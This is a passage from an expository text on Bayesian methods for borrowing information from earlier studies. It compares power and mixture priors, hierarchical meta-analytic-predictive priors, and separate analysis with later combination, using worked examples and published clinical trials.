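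The next step is to compare how well the two parts predicted study 2's estimate of 0.10. The informative part predicted a value around 0.50 with a variance of 0.04 + 0.01, the sum of the two squared standard errors. The curve for this prediction has a height of 0.36 at 0.10. The vague part predicted a value around 0 with a variance of 1 + 0.01, and its curve has a height of 0.395 at 0.10. Study 2's result was therefore slightly more probable under the vague part.

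Bayes' rule then revises the weights, just as it revised the probabilities of the two urns:

updated weight = (0.5 × 0.36) ÷ (0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.395) = 0.48

The final posterior is the average of the two separate posteriors, weighted 0.48 and 0.52. Its mean is 0.14 and its 95% interval runs from -0.07 to 0.33. This interval is slightly wider than the one from study 2 alone, because the researcher is still unsure which of the two posteriors to believe.

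The mixture gives study 1 less weight when the two studies disagree, whereas a fixed power stays the same. If study 1 had found an effect of 1.00, the informative part of the mixture would keep a weight of only about 0.001, and the estimate would be almost exactly that of study 2 alone. With a fixed power of 0.5, the estimate would be 0.20.

### How the vague part can increase borrowing

The updated weight depends heavily on the width of the vague part. If the vague part has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the updated weight of the informative part is about 0.90 instead of 0.48, and the estimate rises to 0.17. A researcher who widened the vague part to be more cautious would therefore rely more on study 1.

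This happens because a very wide curve is also very low. With a standard deviation of 10, the vague part spreads its predictions from about -20 to 20, so it gives little probability to any particular result. The informative part gives 0.10 a fairly low probability, but the vague part gives it even less. An infinitely wide vague part leaves all the weight on study 1, however strongly the studies conflict. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) links this to Lindley's paradox, a general difficulty with comparing a precise hypothesis and a very vague one.

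The usual precaution is a unit-information prior, which makes the vague part as informative as a single observation. For a comparison of two groups, this can mean one participant in each. In the invented example, this gives the vague part a standard deviation of about 1.4 and study 1 a weight of 0.56. Using this prior makes results easier to compare across analyses, but the choice of a single observation is a convention.

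*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) argues that a vague part of this width also has drawbacks. It still pulls the estimate slightly towards its own centre, so the researcher must choose that centre, and the pull grows when the new data lie far away. Ratta and colleagues prefer a much wider vague part, with a lower starting weight on the informative part to compensate. In the invented example, a standard deviation of 10 and a starting weight of 0.09 would give the same updated weight of 0.48 as before.

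The solution works, but it makes the starting weight harder to interpret. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues consider the weight an intuitive measure of how much a researcher discounts the original study. But if weights of 0.09 and 0.50 can lead to the same conclusion, neither number means much unless the researcher also reports the width of the vague part.

Adding a vague part to the prior can also make it much less informative without changing the average estimate. In a small simulated trial in *Comparing Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing and Synthetic Control Methods* (2026), with 30 patients in each group, adding the vague part reduced the information in the prior from the equivalent of 8.9 patients to 3.3, but the average estimate was 0.22 both with and without it.

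### Three replications of one experiment

Macrì-Demartino and colleagues tested mixture priors on an experiment about "moral credentialing", the theory that people who have just shown themselves to be unprejudiced are more likely to express prejudice. The original study had 202 participants and found an effect of 0.21 with a standard error of 0.06, on a transformed correlation scale. Twenty laboratories later repeated the study, and Macrì-Demartino and colleagues picked three whose results varied widely.

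They used a unit-information prior for the vague part and gave both parts equal starting weights. The updated weights in the last column follow from their published Bayes factors, which compare how well the two parts predicted each result.

| Replication | Effect | Standard error | Updated weight on the original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Montana State | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
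| Ashland | -0.18 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

For Toronto and Montana State, borrowing from the original study shortened the 95% interval by more than 40%. For Ashland, it lengthened the interval from [-0.41, 0.04] to [-0.40, 0.17]. Ashland's posterior had a small second hump near the original result, representing the remaining chance that the original study was right. A single average is a poor summary of a curve with two humps, so Macrì-Demartino and colleagues recommend checking the posterior's shape.

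They also calculated how far the starting weight would have to change to alter each conclusion. The intervals for Toronto and Montana State stayed above zero at every weight, including zero, so readers can accept those two conclusions without agreeing on a weight. The Ashland interval excluded zero, and so would count as evidence for the effect, only if the original study started with almost full weight (at least 0.996).

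On the same data, the normalised power prior and a hierarchical model, which treats the studies as related but different, also used the earlier results when they agreed with the new ones. The mixture prior gave the narrowest intervals in those cases. But a narrow interval is an advantage only if it contains the true effect, which is unknown in a real replication.

### What simulations show

In *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025), Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues simulated trials in children that borrowed from completed trials in adults. They based the simulations on six real treatments, including botox for stiff leg muscles and belimumab for lupus. The children's trials ranged from one sixth the size of the adult trials to the same size. They set the true effect in children to the adult estimate, half of it, or zero.

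The next table gives the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth) divided by the error from analysing the children's trial alone. Values below 1 mean that borrowing reduced the error. Each figure is a median over the simulated designs and the settings of the method.

| Method | Same effect | Half the effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | 0.08 | 0.72 | 2.66 |
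| Power prior, fixed power | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.78 |
| Normalised power prior | 0.23 | 0.61 | 1.58 |
| Mixture prior | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| Test-then-pool | 0.59 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Commensurate prior | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The methods that gained most when the adult trial was a good guide generally lost most when it was a bad one. Full pooling was the extreme case, with a 95% interval that contained the true effect only about 4% of the time when the treatment did nothing in children. Discounting the adult results reduced both the gains and the losses. No method was best on every measure, and most raised the false positive rate.

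The methods that adapt to the data often adapted only a little. In the botox example with 117 children in each group, the mixture prior borrowed the equivalent of 134 participants per group when the effects matched, and still borrowed 74 when the treatment had no effect in children. The commensurate prior was the safest, but only with some settings. With two of them, its error was never more than 8% above that of the children's trial alone. With a much vaguer setting, the error reached about 2.5 times that of the children's trial, because a setting that looked neutral led to heavy borrowing, as it had with the mixture prior.

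For most methods, borrowing from the adult results reduced the error only if the true effect in children was within about one and a half standard errors of the adult estimate. Fauvel and colleagues note that the children's trial alone could hardly detect a difference that small. Researchers can therefore use the new data to detect a large conflict, but not to confirm that borrowing is safe.

The same comparison applies to the invented example, with study 1's estimate fixed at 0.50. Including study 1 at full weight gives a better estimate than study 2 alone if the true effect in study 2 is within 0.30 of study 1's estimate, so at least 0.20. At half weight, the true effect only has to be within 0.41, so at least 0.09. Study 2's estimate was 0.10, so including study 1 at full weight probably made the estimate worse, while including it at half weight was about as likely to improve the estimate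 as to make it worse.

### Whether the discount is arbitrary

The main objection to discounting is that probability theory provides no basis for choosing a power of 0.5 or a starting weight of one half over other values. Brophy and Joseph described their percentages as arbitrary. Researchers who are free to choose the discount may be able to pick one that produces the conclusion they want.

Supporters can reply that full weight and no weight are choices too. Giving study 1 full weight means assuming that it is unbiased and measures exactly the same effect as study 2, while giving it no weight means assuming that it contains no useful information about that effect, which few people would believe of a study they considered relevant enough to cite. In the invented example, the combined interval excludes zero only if the power is above about 0.94, so concluding that there is an effect requires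 giving study 1 almost full weight. A researcher who used full weight without comment would hide this from readers.

This reply shows that researchers cannot avoid choosing a weight, but it does not justify any particular one. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) describes a mathematical result that does not justify one either. Among all possible priors, the power prior minimises a weighted average of its divergences from the extremes of ignoring the earlier data and pooling them fully. This supports the form of the power prior as a compromise between the two, but the weight in the average is the power itself, so researchers still have to choose it.

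Reporting the result for a range of discounts, as Brophy and Joseph did, at least lets readers choose their own. This works best when the conclusion holds across the range, as it did for the Toronto and Montana State replications. Otherwise, someone still has to argue for a particular discount, preferably before seeing the new data.

The most useful way to argue for a discount is to express it as a belief about how much the true effects differ between studies. In the invented example, a power of 0.5 is equivalent to believing that the true effects in the two studies typically differ by about 0.20. Researchers can check that belief against other studies of the same question, which they cannot do with the percentage alone.

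The translation also shows that no single percentage suits every study. If study 1 had been much larger, with a standard error of 0.05, a typical difference of 0.20 would imply a power of about 0.06. Giving study 1 half weight instead would leave it with twice the precision of study 2 and produce a combined estimate of 0.37.

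## The case for treating studies as related but different

Researchers who have a view about how much true effects differ between studies can build it into a hierarchical model, which gives each study its own true effect and assumes that these effects come from a common distribution. They do not need to convert their view into a percentage or a starting weight. Alt and colleagues say the hierarchical model is arguably the most widely used Bayesian model for constructing informative priors.

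### Exchangeability

The case for the model starts from a judgement called exchangeability. Researchers regard studies as exchangeable if, before seeing the results, they have no reason to expect a larger true effect in one than in another. Swapping the labels "study 1" and "study 2" would not change their expectations. The true effects may still differ, even by a lot, as long as nobody could have predicted the direction. Study 1's larger estimate does not count against exchangeability, because researchers did not know it beforehand.

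The textbook chapter *Bayesian hierarchical models* illustrates exchangeability with three draws, without replacement, from a box that holds one black ball and two red ones. The draws affect one another, because only red balls remain after the black one is drawn. But the black ball is equally likely to come first, second or third, so the draws are exchangeable. Successive trials in a psychology experiment usually aren't exchangeable, because participants get tired or improve with practice.

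In 1931 Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that connects this judgement to a model. If a sequence is exchangeable and could go on indefinitely, its probabilities are the same as if each item were drawn independently from one unknown distribution. (The three balls do not qualify, because that sequence has to end.) The unknown distribution needs a prior, so the chapter describes priors as a necessary consequence of exchangeability rather than an arbitrary addition.

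For a series of studies, the items are the true effects. The theorem supports treating them as draws from a common distribution, but it does not specify its shape. Most researchers assume a normal curve, largely for convenience, and could not tell from a handful of studies if that assumption were wrong.

Knowledge about the studies can also rule out exchangeability. If study 1 recruited students and study 2 recruited pensioners, researchers who expected the treatment to work better in young people would expect a larger effect in study 1. With many studies, they could add age to the model and treat the studies as exchangeable apart from the age difference, but two studies are too few to estimate how the effect varies with age.

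### A true effect for each study

Weber, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*, write the model in two lines:

estimate in study j ~ Normal(θⱼ, sⱼ²)

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution", and the brackets contain a mean and a variance. In the first line, θⱼ is the true effect in study j and sⱼ is the standard error of its estimate. In the second, μ is the overall mean of the true effects and τ is their standard deviation, the between-study variation. Both lines apply to the new study as well as the old ones. Researchers usually give μ a vague prior.

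If τ is zero, all the studies share one true effect and the model reduces to posterior passing. If τ is extremely large, the earlier studies contribute almost nothing to the analysis of study 2. Values in between give partial pooling. With a τ of 0.20 and an overall mean of 0.30, for example, 95% of true effects would lie between about -0.09 and 0.69. The model allows for this scatter but, like posterior passing, it does not allow for an error that all the earlier studies share.

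### The prior for the next study

The model and the result of study 1 together give a prior for study 2. Suppose τ is 0.20. Study 1's estimate of its own true effect is 0.50, with a standard error of 0.20 and so a variance of 0.04. That true effect may differ from the overall mean, which adds τ², or 0.04, and the true effect in study 2 may also differ from it, which adds another 0.04. The prior for study 2 is therefore a normal curve centred on 0.50 with a variance of 0.12.

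*Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (2010) calls this approach meta-analytic-predictive, because researchers use a meta-analysis of the earlier studies to predict the true effect in the next one. A variance of 0.12 corresponds to a precision of 8.33, a third of the 25 that study 1 has under posterior passing. The combined estimate is

(8.33 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.10) ÷ 108.33 = 0.131

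The 95% interval runs from -0.06 to 0.32, and the probability of a positive effect is about 91%. A power prior with a power of one third would give the same answer.

When there are several earlier studies, a random-effects meta-analysis first combines them, weighting each estimate by 1 ÷ (sⱼ² + τ²). The variance of the overall mean is one divided by the sum of these weights. Adding τ² to that variance gives the variance of the prior for the next study.

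### One model for all the studies

Researchers can also fit a single hierarchical model to the old and new studies together, without first deriving a prior from the old ones. Weber and colleagues note that this gives exactly the same posterior for the new study, just as updating in stages or all at once gave the same result in the urn example.

The invented example confirms it. When τ is 0.20, the weights for the overall mean are 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 for study 1 and 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 for study 2, so the estimate of that mean is

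(12.5 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.10) ÷ 32.5 = 0.254

The model then combines study 2's own estimate, which has a precision of 100, with the overall mean, which has a precision of 1 ÷ τ² = 25 as a guide to any one study:

(100 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.254) ÷ 125 = 0.131

The joint analysis also lowers the estimate of study 1's true effect from 0.50 to 0.38. It therefore gives three estimates, 0.38 for study 1, 0.13 for study 2 and 0.25 for the average across studies of this kind, whereas posterior passing gave only one, 0.18. A doctor whose patients resemble those in study 2 would want the estimate of 0.13, while someone planning a study in a new population would be more interested in the average of 0.25.

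Although the two routes are equivalent, Chen and colleagues point out that building the prior first lets researchers fix the whole prior before they see any new data. This is useful when they must submit their plans to a regulator.

### How many participants a prior is worth

The effective sample size of a prior is the number of new participants who would provide as much information as the prior does. *Using phase II data for the analysis of phase III studies* (2016) gives an approximate formula, which compares the prior's variance with the variance it would have if τ were zero:

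effective sample size = number of earlier participants × (variance with τ = 0 ÷ actual variance)

Study 1 had about 100 participants, so its effective sample size when τ is 0.20 is 100 × (0.04 ÷ 0.12), or about 33. The next table shows how the effective sample size changes with more earlier studies just like it.

| Number of earlier studies | Participants in them | Variance of the prior | Effective sample size |
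|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.120 | 33 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.080 | 50 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.056 | 71 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.048 | 83 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.041 | 98 |

The prior's effective sample size never exceeds 100. More studies make the overall mean more certain, but the true effect in the next study can still differ from that mean, so the variance of the prior cannot fall below τ², which is 0.04. Study 2 had about 400 participants, so the earlier studies together can count for at most a quarter as much as study 2, however many there are.

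The maximum effective sample size is even smaller with only one earlier study. If study 1 had been infinitely large, researchers would know its true effect exactly, but not how far that effect was from the overall mean. The prior variance would be 2τ², or 0.08, and the effective sample size would be 50. Under this model, twenty studies of 100 people are worth about 91 new participants, while one study of 2,000 people is worth about 49.

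*Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* gives three real examples of how much variation between studies reduces the information from earlier control groups. Eleven trials with 930 control patients and fairly little variation were equivalent to about 90 patients. Four trials with 363 patients and moderate to substantial variation were equivalent to about 20. A single trial with 14 patients was equivalent to 7, assuming substantial variation. It lost a smaller share of its information because the result of such a small trial is already so uncertain that between-study variation adds relatively little.

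When a prior is not a normal curve, its effective sample size depends on how one calculates it. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, show that two existing types of method gave 33 and 133 patients for the same long-tailed prior. They argue that under a sound method, collecting data from N more patients should, on average, raise the effective sample size by exactly N. Their own method meets this requirement and gives 67.

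They also apply it to a trial of the cancer drug imatinib in ten subtypes of sarcoma, treating each subtype as a separate study. Only two patients had rhabdomyosarcoma, and neither responded. The hierarchical model's estimate for that subtype had an effective sample size of 54, so almost all the information came from patients with other subtypes. An oncologist with a specific reason to expect a different response in rhabdomyosarcoma would not regard the subtypes as exchangeable and should not accept the figure of 54.

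### Eight earlier trials and six placebo patients

Baeten, Baraliakos and colleagues (2013), in *Anti-interleukin-17A monoclonal antibody secukinumab in treatment of ankylosing spondylitis*, used a meta-analytic-predictive prior in a trial of the new antibody secukinumab for a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine. They measured how many patients improved by at least 20% on a standard set of criteria after six weeks. Eight earlier trials of other drugs had measured the same outcome in patients on placebo.

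The prior covered only the placebo group. Baeten and colleagues gave the response rate on secukinumab an uninformative prior, so any evidence that the drug worked had to come from the new trial. According to Schmidli and Weber (2018), a traditional design would have had 24 patients in each group. The prior let the investigators assign 24 to secukinumab and only 6 to placebo.

Baeten and colleagues report 533 earlier patients, though the trial-by-trial figures in Weber and colleagues' list add up to 513. Placebo response rates ranged from 12% to 37%. The resulting prior was equivalent to 11 responders among 43 patients, so each earlier patient counted for about a twelfth of a new one.

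In the new trial, one of the six placebo patients responded. Adding this result to the prior gives 12 responders among 49, or 24%. Fourteen of the 23 secukinumab patients in the analysis responded, and their estimated response rate was 59%. The probability that secukinumab was better than placebo was 99.8%, above the 95% the investigators set as their criterion for success.

The prior supplied 43 of the 49 patients' worth of information about placebo. The six new patients could hardly have corrected an error in it, especially since only three of them reached the six-week assessment, as *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* stresses. Baeten and colleagues counted the patients who dropped out as non-responders.

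Borrowing may not have changed the trial's conclusion. If the placebo group had started with the same uninformative prior as the secukinumab group, the probability that the drug was better would still have been about 98%. However, Fisher's exact test, the standard analysis for the traditional design, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.07 for the same 29 patients. The prior reduced the standard deviation of the placebo response rate from about 14 percentage points to 6. It also made such a small trial worth running. Baeten and colleagues had calculated that 20 patients on secukinumab and 5 on placebo would give a 90% chance of success if the true response rates were 60% and 25%.

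The figure of 43 patients depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. When Neuenschwander and colleagues analysed the same eight trials again, their preferred method gave 36 or 38, depending on the curve they used to approximate the prior. Other methods gave figures from 26 to 91.

More basically, τ itself is uncertain, even with eight trials and over 500 patients. Weber and colleagues estimated it from those trials at 0.36 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.87. With a τ of 0.36 and a placebo response rate of about 25%, the earlier trials could provide no more information than about 40 patients would. That limit would be more than 2,500 patients at the low end of the interval and 7 at the high end.

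### Too few studies to estimate τ

Researchers with only one earlier study cannot estimate τ before the new data arrive, because a single result contains no information about how results vary between studies. The next table repeats the calculation for the invented example with different values of τ.

| τ | Effective sample size of study 1 | Combined estimate | 95% interval | Probability of a positive effect |
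|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.180 | 0.005 to 0.355 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 89 | 0.173 | -0.005 to 0.350 | 97% |
| 0.20 | 33 | 0.131 | -0.06 to 0.32 | 91% |
| 0.50 | 7 | 0.107 | -0.09 to 0.30 | 86% |

The result is almost the same as with posterior passing when τ is 0.05, and almost the same as analysing study 2 alone when τ is 0.50. The interval excludes zero only if τ is below about 0.035, which means almost no variation between studies.

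Study 2 provides little evidence about the size of τ. The gap of 0.40 between the two estimates is most probable if τ is about 0.23, but it is only 1.7 times as probable then as if τ were zero, and only 1.3 times as probable as if τ were 0.50.

Analysts usually treat τ as unknown and give it its own prior, often a half-normal distribution, which is the right-hand half of a normal curve centred on zero. This accounts for the uncertainty about τ, but the analyst must then choose the prior's scale. In the invented example, the combined estimate is 0.16 with a scale of 0.1, 0.13 with a scale of 0.5 and 0.12 with a scale of 1. The two studies provide little evidence for choosing between these scales, so the choice has to rest on how much effects vary in other studies of similar questions.

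A prior that looks neutral can again have a strong effect. Neuenschwander and colleagues warn against the still popular prior that makes all values of τ up to some high limit equally likely. It puts most of the probability on unrealistically large values, so the earlier studies have little influence. With a limit of 10, the combined estimate in the example would be 0.108, barely different from the 0.10 of study 2 alone. For the eight placebo trials, Neuenschwander and colleagues chose a half-normal prior with scale 1 for τ, measured in log-odds, which makes values of τ above 2 unlikely.

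Weber and colleagues consider the prior on τ crucial when there are fewer than five trials. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes software that builds a prior from three earlier trials and keeps the full posterior distribution of τ, so that reviewers can see how much variation the analysis assumed. Penn notes that the FDA, in draft guidance, asks companies to show that their conclusions hold under other reasonable priors. In the invented example, the conclusion that the effect is positive would fail such a check, but a conclusion only that the effect is unlikely to exceed 0.40 would pass.

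Treating τ as unknown has one clear advantage over fixing it. The model automatically gives the earlier study less weight when the studies conflict strongly, because a large conflict is evidence that τ is large. Suppose study 1 had found 1.00 instead of 0.50. With τ fixed at 0.20, the combined estimate would rise from 0.13 to 0.17. With a half-normal prior on τ (scale 0.5), it would fall slightly, from 0.126 to 0.120. Some statisticians want the earlier study's weight to drop faster as the conflict grows. *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) mixes the prior with a vague one for that purpose.

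## The case for analysing each study alone and combining afterwards

Posterior passing, power priors and hierarchical models all use study 1 when estimating the effect in study 2. Researchers who take the fourth view would analyse study 2 alone, report an effect of 0.10 with an interval from -0.10 to 0.30, and combine the two studies in a separate analysis. They accept that study 1 is evidence, but object to including it in an estimate that readers will take for the result of study 2 alone.

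### Replication as an independent check

Researchers often repeat a study to find out whether the first result was a fluke. *Combining support for hypotheses over heterogeneous studies with Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Volker and Klugkist, 2023) argues that findings gain credibility only when they recur in new data. When the result of study 1 is used as the prior for study 2, study 2's interval runs from 0.005 to 0.355. Anyone counting intervals above zero would count both studies as successes, although study 2's own data are inconclusive.

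The prior makes the check easier to pass. When study 2 is analysed alone, its estimate must be about 0.20 or higher for the interval to lie above zero. With study 1 as the prior, 0.094 is enough. If the true effect is zero, chance produces an estimate of at least 0.094 about 17% of the time, compared with 2.5% for 0.20.

A more precise study 1 would make the check almost impossible to fail. If its standard error were 0.05, the combined interval would stay above zero unless study 2 found an effect below -1.56, three times as large as study 1's and in the opposite direction. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance* describes the same danger in drug trials, where priors based on earlier studies may determine the conclusion whatever the new data show.

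Supporters of informative priors can reply that researchers can test whether the two studies agree before combining them, instead of using the posterior as the check. Dudey and colleagues did this with their 2018 and 2020 data. But readers who want to judge the agreement for themselves still need study 2's own result.

Studies analysed separately can still be wrong in the same way if they use the same flawed measure. Volker and Klugkist therefore also recommend conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different methods.

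### Adding a prior and removing one

A reader who has study 2's own result can combine it with any prior. Someone who fully trusts study 1 gets 0.18, someone who gives it half weight gets 0.144, and someone who thinks it worthless keeps 0.10. A reader who has only the combined estimate of 0.18 must remove study 1's contribution before applying a different prior.

With normal curves, this is a matter of subtraction. The precision of study 2 is 125 - 25 = 100, and its estimate is

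(125 × 0.18 - 25 × 0.50) ÷ 100 = 0.10

Readers can subtract the prior from the posterior to recover the new study's result only if the report states the prior exactly, and even then rounding can make the answer wrong. Suppose the prior's standard error is 0.05 and the new study's is 0.20. The posterior standard error is 0.0485, which a journal might print as 0.05. A reader who did the subtraction would then conclude that the new study contained no information. With a mixture prior, the reader would need the whole posterior curve.

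Readers may particularly want to remove a prior that a drug company chose. Commenting on the FDA's draft guidance, Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd warned of a "loss of objectivity" from priors specific to a sponsor or investigator. Gelman (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, replied that priors rest on evidence too, and that transparency is the remedy for bad ones. But Gelman agreed that anyone using an informative prior should also report the result with a noninformative prior or a non-Bayesian method, so readers can see what difference the prior made.

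### Counting the same study twice

A reviewer who wants to pool the two studies needs the estimates 0.50 and 0.10. Suppose the reviewer instead takes 0.18 from the abstract of study 2, without noticing that it already includes study 1. The pooled estimate is then

(25 × 0.50 + 125 × 0.18) ÷ 150 = 0.233

Counting study 1 twice gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.39 instead of the correct 0.005 to 0.355, which makes a borderline result look secure.

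The double counting gets worse as the chain of studies gets longer. Suppose five equally large studies each use the previous posterior as their prior, and a reviewer pools all five posteriors. The first study counts five times, the second four times and the last only once. The pooled result appears to contain as much information as fifteen studies, and a third of its weight comes from the first study.

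Meta-analysts make similar mistakes, such as double counting, even when they don't use Bayesian priors. In *Overstating the evidence*, Senn (2009) gives examples from leading medical journals. He considers double counting more serious than missing studies, which have received more attention.

Supporters of informative priors have a good reply, which is to publish the likelihood or the raw data beside the posterior. For study 2, that means printing the estimate and standard error from its own data, both 0.10. A reviewer who pools the likelihoods counts every study once, and a reader who dislikes the prior can ignore it. This solves the problem as long as authors print both results and reviewers use the right one. The remaining dispute is then mostly about which result to put in the abstract.

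### Updating a meta-analysis after every trial

Researchers can combine results while a field is still producing studies. In a cumulative meta-analysis, they analyse each trial on its own and recalculate the pooled result whenever a new trial appears.

Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, applied this method to 15 treatments and preventive measures for heart attacks. One was streptokinase, the clot-dissolving drug that GUSTO later compared with t-PA. Investigators ran 33 trials of it between 1959 and 1988. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled odds ratio for death was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.92. The next 25 trials enrolled another 34,542 patients and narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate. Two of these later trials, GISSI (11,712 patients) and ISIS-2 (17,187),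 enrolled more than four fifths of the additional patients.

If the 1973 result was already reliable, doctors could have adopted streptokinase many years earlier, and many patients in the later trials went without an effective treatment. The example supports combining results promptly, but not necessarily in a separate step. Posterior passing is itself a fixed-effect meta-analysis and could have given a similar running estimate.

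Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, dispute that the evidence was conclusive in 1973. Each time a new trial is added, the pooled result could become significant by chance, so the first significant result is weaker evidence than it looks. They reanalysed the trials with a method that requires a more extreme result while the number of patients is small. The pooled result passed this test only with the ISAM trial in 1985, and both GISSI and ISIS-2 had started before ISAM's results came out.

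Boesen and Gluud also doubt that anyone should have pooled these trials. Eight of the early trials compared streptokinase with heparin and only four with a placebo, and the largest trials counted deaths over periods from three weeks to six months. Before GISSI and ISIS-2, ISAM was the only large, blinded trial with a placebo group. When they kept only the trials with placebo or untreated controls, the result was just on the conventional threshold for significance after GISSI and clearly beyond it only after ISIS-2. They conclude that GISSI and ISIS-2 were justified.

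Keeping each study's result separate makes it easier to exclude studies later. The researchers could drop the heparin trials from their reanalysis because every trial had its own result. If each trial had reported only a posterior based on all its predecessors, they would first have had to work out what each trial had contributed on its own.

### When earlier results decide which studies exist

Investigators often look at the results so far when deciding whether to run another study. In *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis*, Ter Schure and Grünwald (2019) show that this distorts a later meta-analysis even if every study is published, an effect they call accumulation bias. Each study is unbiased on its own, but promising early results are more likely to lead to further studies, so a long series of studies probably began well.

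In their "Gold Rush" example, the treatment has no effect. A significant positive result always leads to another study, and a significant negative one ends the series. After a non-significant result, the chance of another study is 10% if it was the first study and 2% if it was a later one. The next table gives the share of fixed-effect meta-analyses that would wrongly find an effect. The intended rate is 5%.

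| Studies in the series | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 53% |

Ter Schure and Grünwald chose extreme values to make the problem visible. The rates also apply only to series that reach the given length. Under these rules, about one ineffective treatment in 190 would get a third study, and about one in 100,000 a fifth.

The bias can also make an effective treatment look worse. In *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis*, Ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026) point out that a third trial usually follows when the first two conflict, but may seem unnecessary when they agree. A meta-analysis of three trials is therefore more likely to include one that missed a real effect.

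### E-values

Ter Schure and Grünwald propose measuring evidence with e-values, which stay valid however investigators decide to continue. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Large values are evidence against the hypothesis. Researchers can multiply the e-values of successive studies, and no study needs a prior taken from earlier results. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

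*ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the calculation with trials of Covid-19 vaccines. The FDA wanted evidence that a vaccine's efficacy was above 30%, and an estimate of at least 50%. If the two groups are equally large and efficacy is 30%, there are 70 infections in the vaccine group for every 100 in the placebo group. The probability that the next infection is in the vaccine group is therefore 70 ÷ 170, or 0.41. With 50% efficacy, it is one third.

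The e-value starts at 1, and each infection multiplies it by the infection's probability under 50% efficacy divided by its probability under 30%. That ratio is 0.81 for an infection in the vaccine group and 1.13 for one in the placebo group. If efficacy is really 30%, the average multiplier is

0.41 × 0.81 + 0.59 × 1.13 = 1

The e-value is then not expected to grow. Ter Schure and Grünwald compare it to a gambler's money in a fair casino, where the gambler cannot expect to profit by choosing when to leave or which game to play next.

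The Pfizer-BioNTech trial had 8 infections in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, which gives an e-value of about 118 million. CureVac's trial had 83 and 145, which gives 1.84. CureVac's conventional analysis failed to rule out an efficacy of 30%, and it had used up its whole allowance for false positives, so nobody could validly extend the test with more data. The e-value of 1.84 is weak evidence, but it can still be multiplied by the e-value of a later trial. If that trial had an e-value of 11, the product would be about 20.

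Suppose both teams in the invented example had agreed in advance to compare an effect of 0.20 with no effect. Study 1 has an e-value of 7.4, and Study 2 has an e-value of exactly 1 because its estimate of 0.10 is halfway between the two hypotheses. Their product, 7.4, is well short of 20, although the conventional combined interval just excludes zero. No other effect they could have agreed on would have raised the product above 7.6.

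Ter Schure and colleagues use the same theory to construct confidence intervals that remain valid after any number of updates. These intervals extend about three standard errors either side of the estimate, instead of 1.96. For the two invented studies, the interval would run from about -0.09 to 0.45. Ter Schure and colleagues used such intervals to combine trials of BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine that researchers hoped would protect healthcare workers against Covid-19. By the end of 2020, before any of the trials had finished, interim data from two trials were enough to conclude that the vaccine had no clinically relevant benefit.

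The wider intervals make real effects harder to detect, sometimes without any benefit. Ter Schure and colleagues give the example of five trials of the drug tecovirimat for mpox, each of which began regardless of the others' results. Further trials were unlikely, so conventional intervals were valid and the wider ones would have wasted information.

Accumulation bias is not in itself a reason to prefer separate analyses to informative priors. The decision to run another study depends on the results so far, but given those results, its probability is the same under every hypothesis, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. Ter Schure and colleagues accept that Bayesian methods are well suited to the problem in theory, but warn that convenient vague priors don't guarantee a limit on errors. E-values guarantee such a limit without anyone having to choose a correct prior, but they don't protect against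 publication bias, because that bias makes the individual results misleading.

### Combining support when effect sizes cannot be pooled

A meta-analysis needs effects on a common scale. If one team measured test scores in an experiment and another ran a survey that recorded only whether students passed, averaging their results may not be meaningful.

Bayesian evidence synthesis, which Kuiper and colleagues proposed in 2013, combines the support that separate studies give a hypothesis. As Volker and Klugkist explain, each study tests its own version of a shared hypothesis and produces a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under that hypothesis than under an alternative. Multiplying the Bayes factors gives the overall support, and the order of the studies makes no difference.

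The invented studies could be pooled, but they still show how the method behaves. The Bayes factor for a positive effect against a non-positive one is about 160 in study 1 and 5.3 in study 2, which multiply to about 850. Under posterior passing, the odds that the effect is positive are about 44 to 1. Study 2 therefore greatly strengthens the case for a positive effect when the Bayes factors are multiplied, but weakens it under posterior passing.

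The two methods disagree because they address different questions. Evidence synthesis uses study 2's estimate of 0.10 only as evidence that the effect is positive. Posterior passing also uses it as evidence that the shared effect is closer to zero than study 1 suggested. Klugkist and Volker (2025), in *Bayesian evidence synthesis for informative hypotheses*, compare evidence synthesis with Bayesian updating to clarify which questions about replication each can answer. The product of 850 compares a positive effect in both studies with a positive effect in neither, and leaves out the possibility that the effect is positive in only one.

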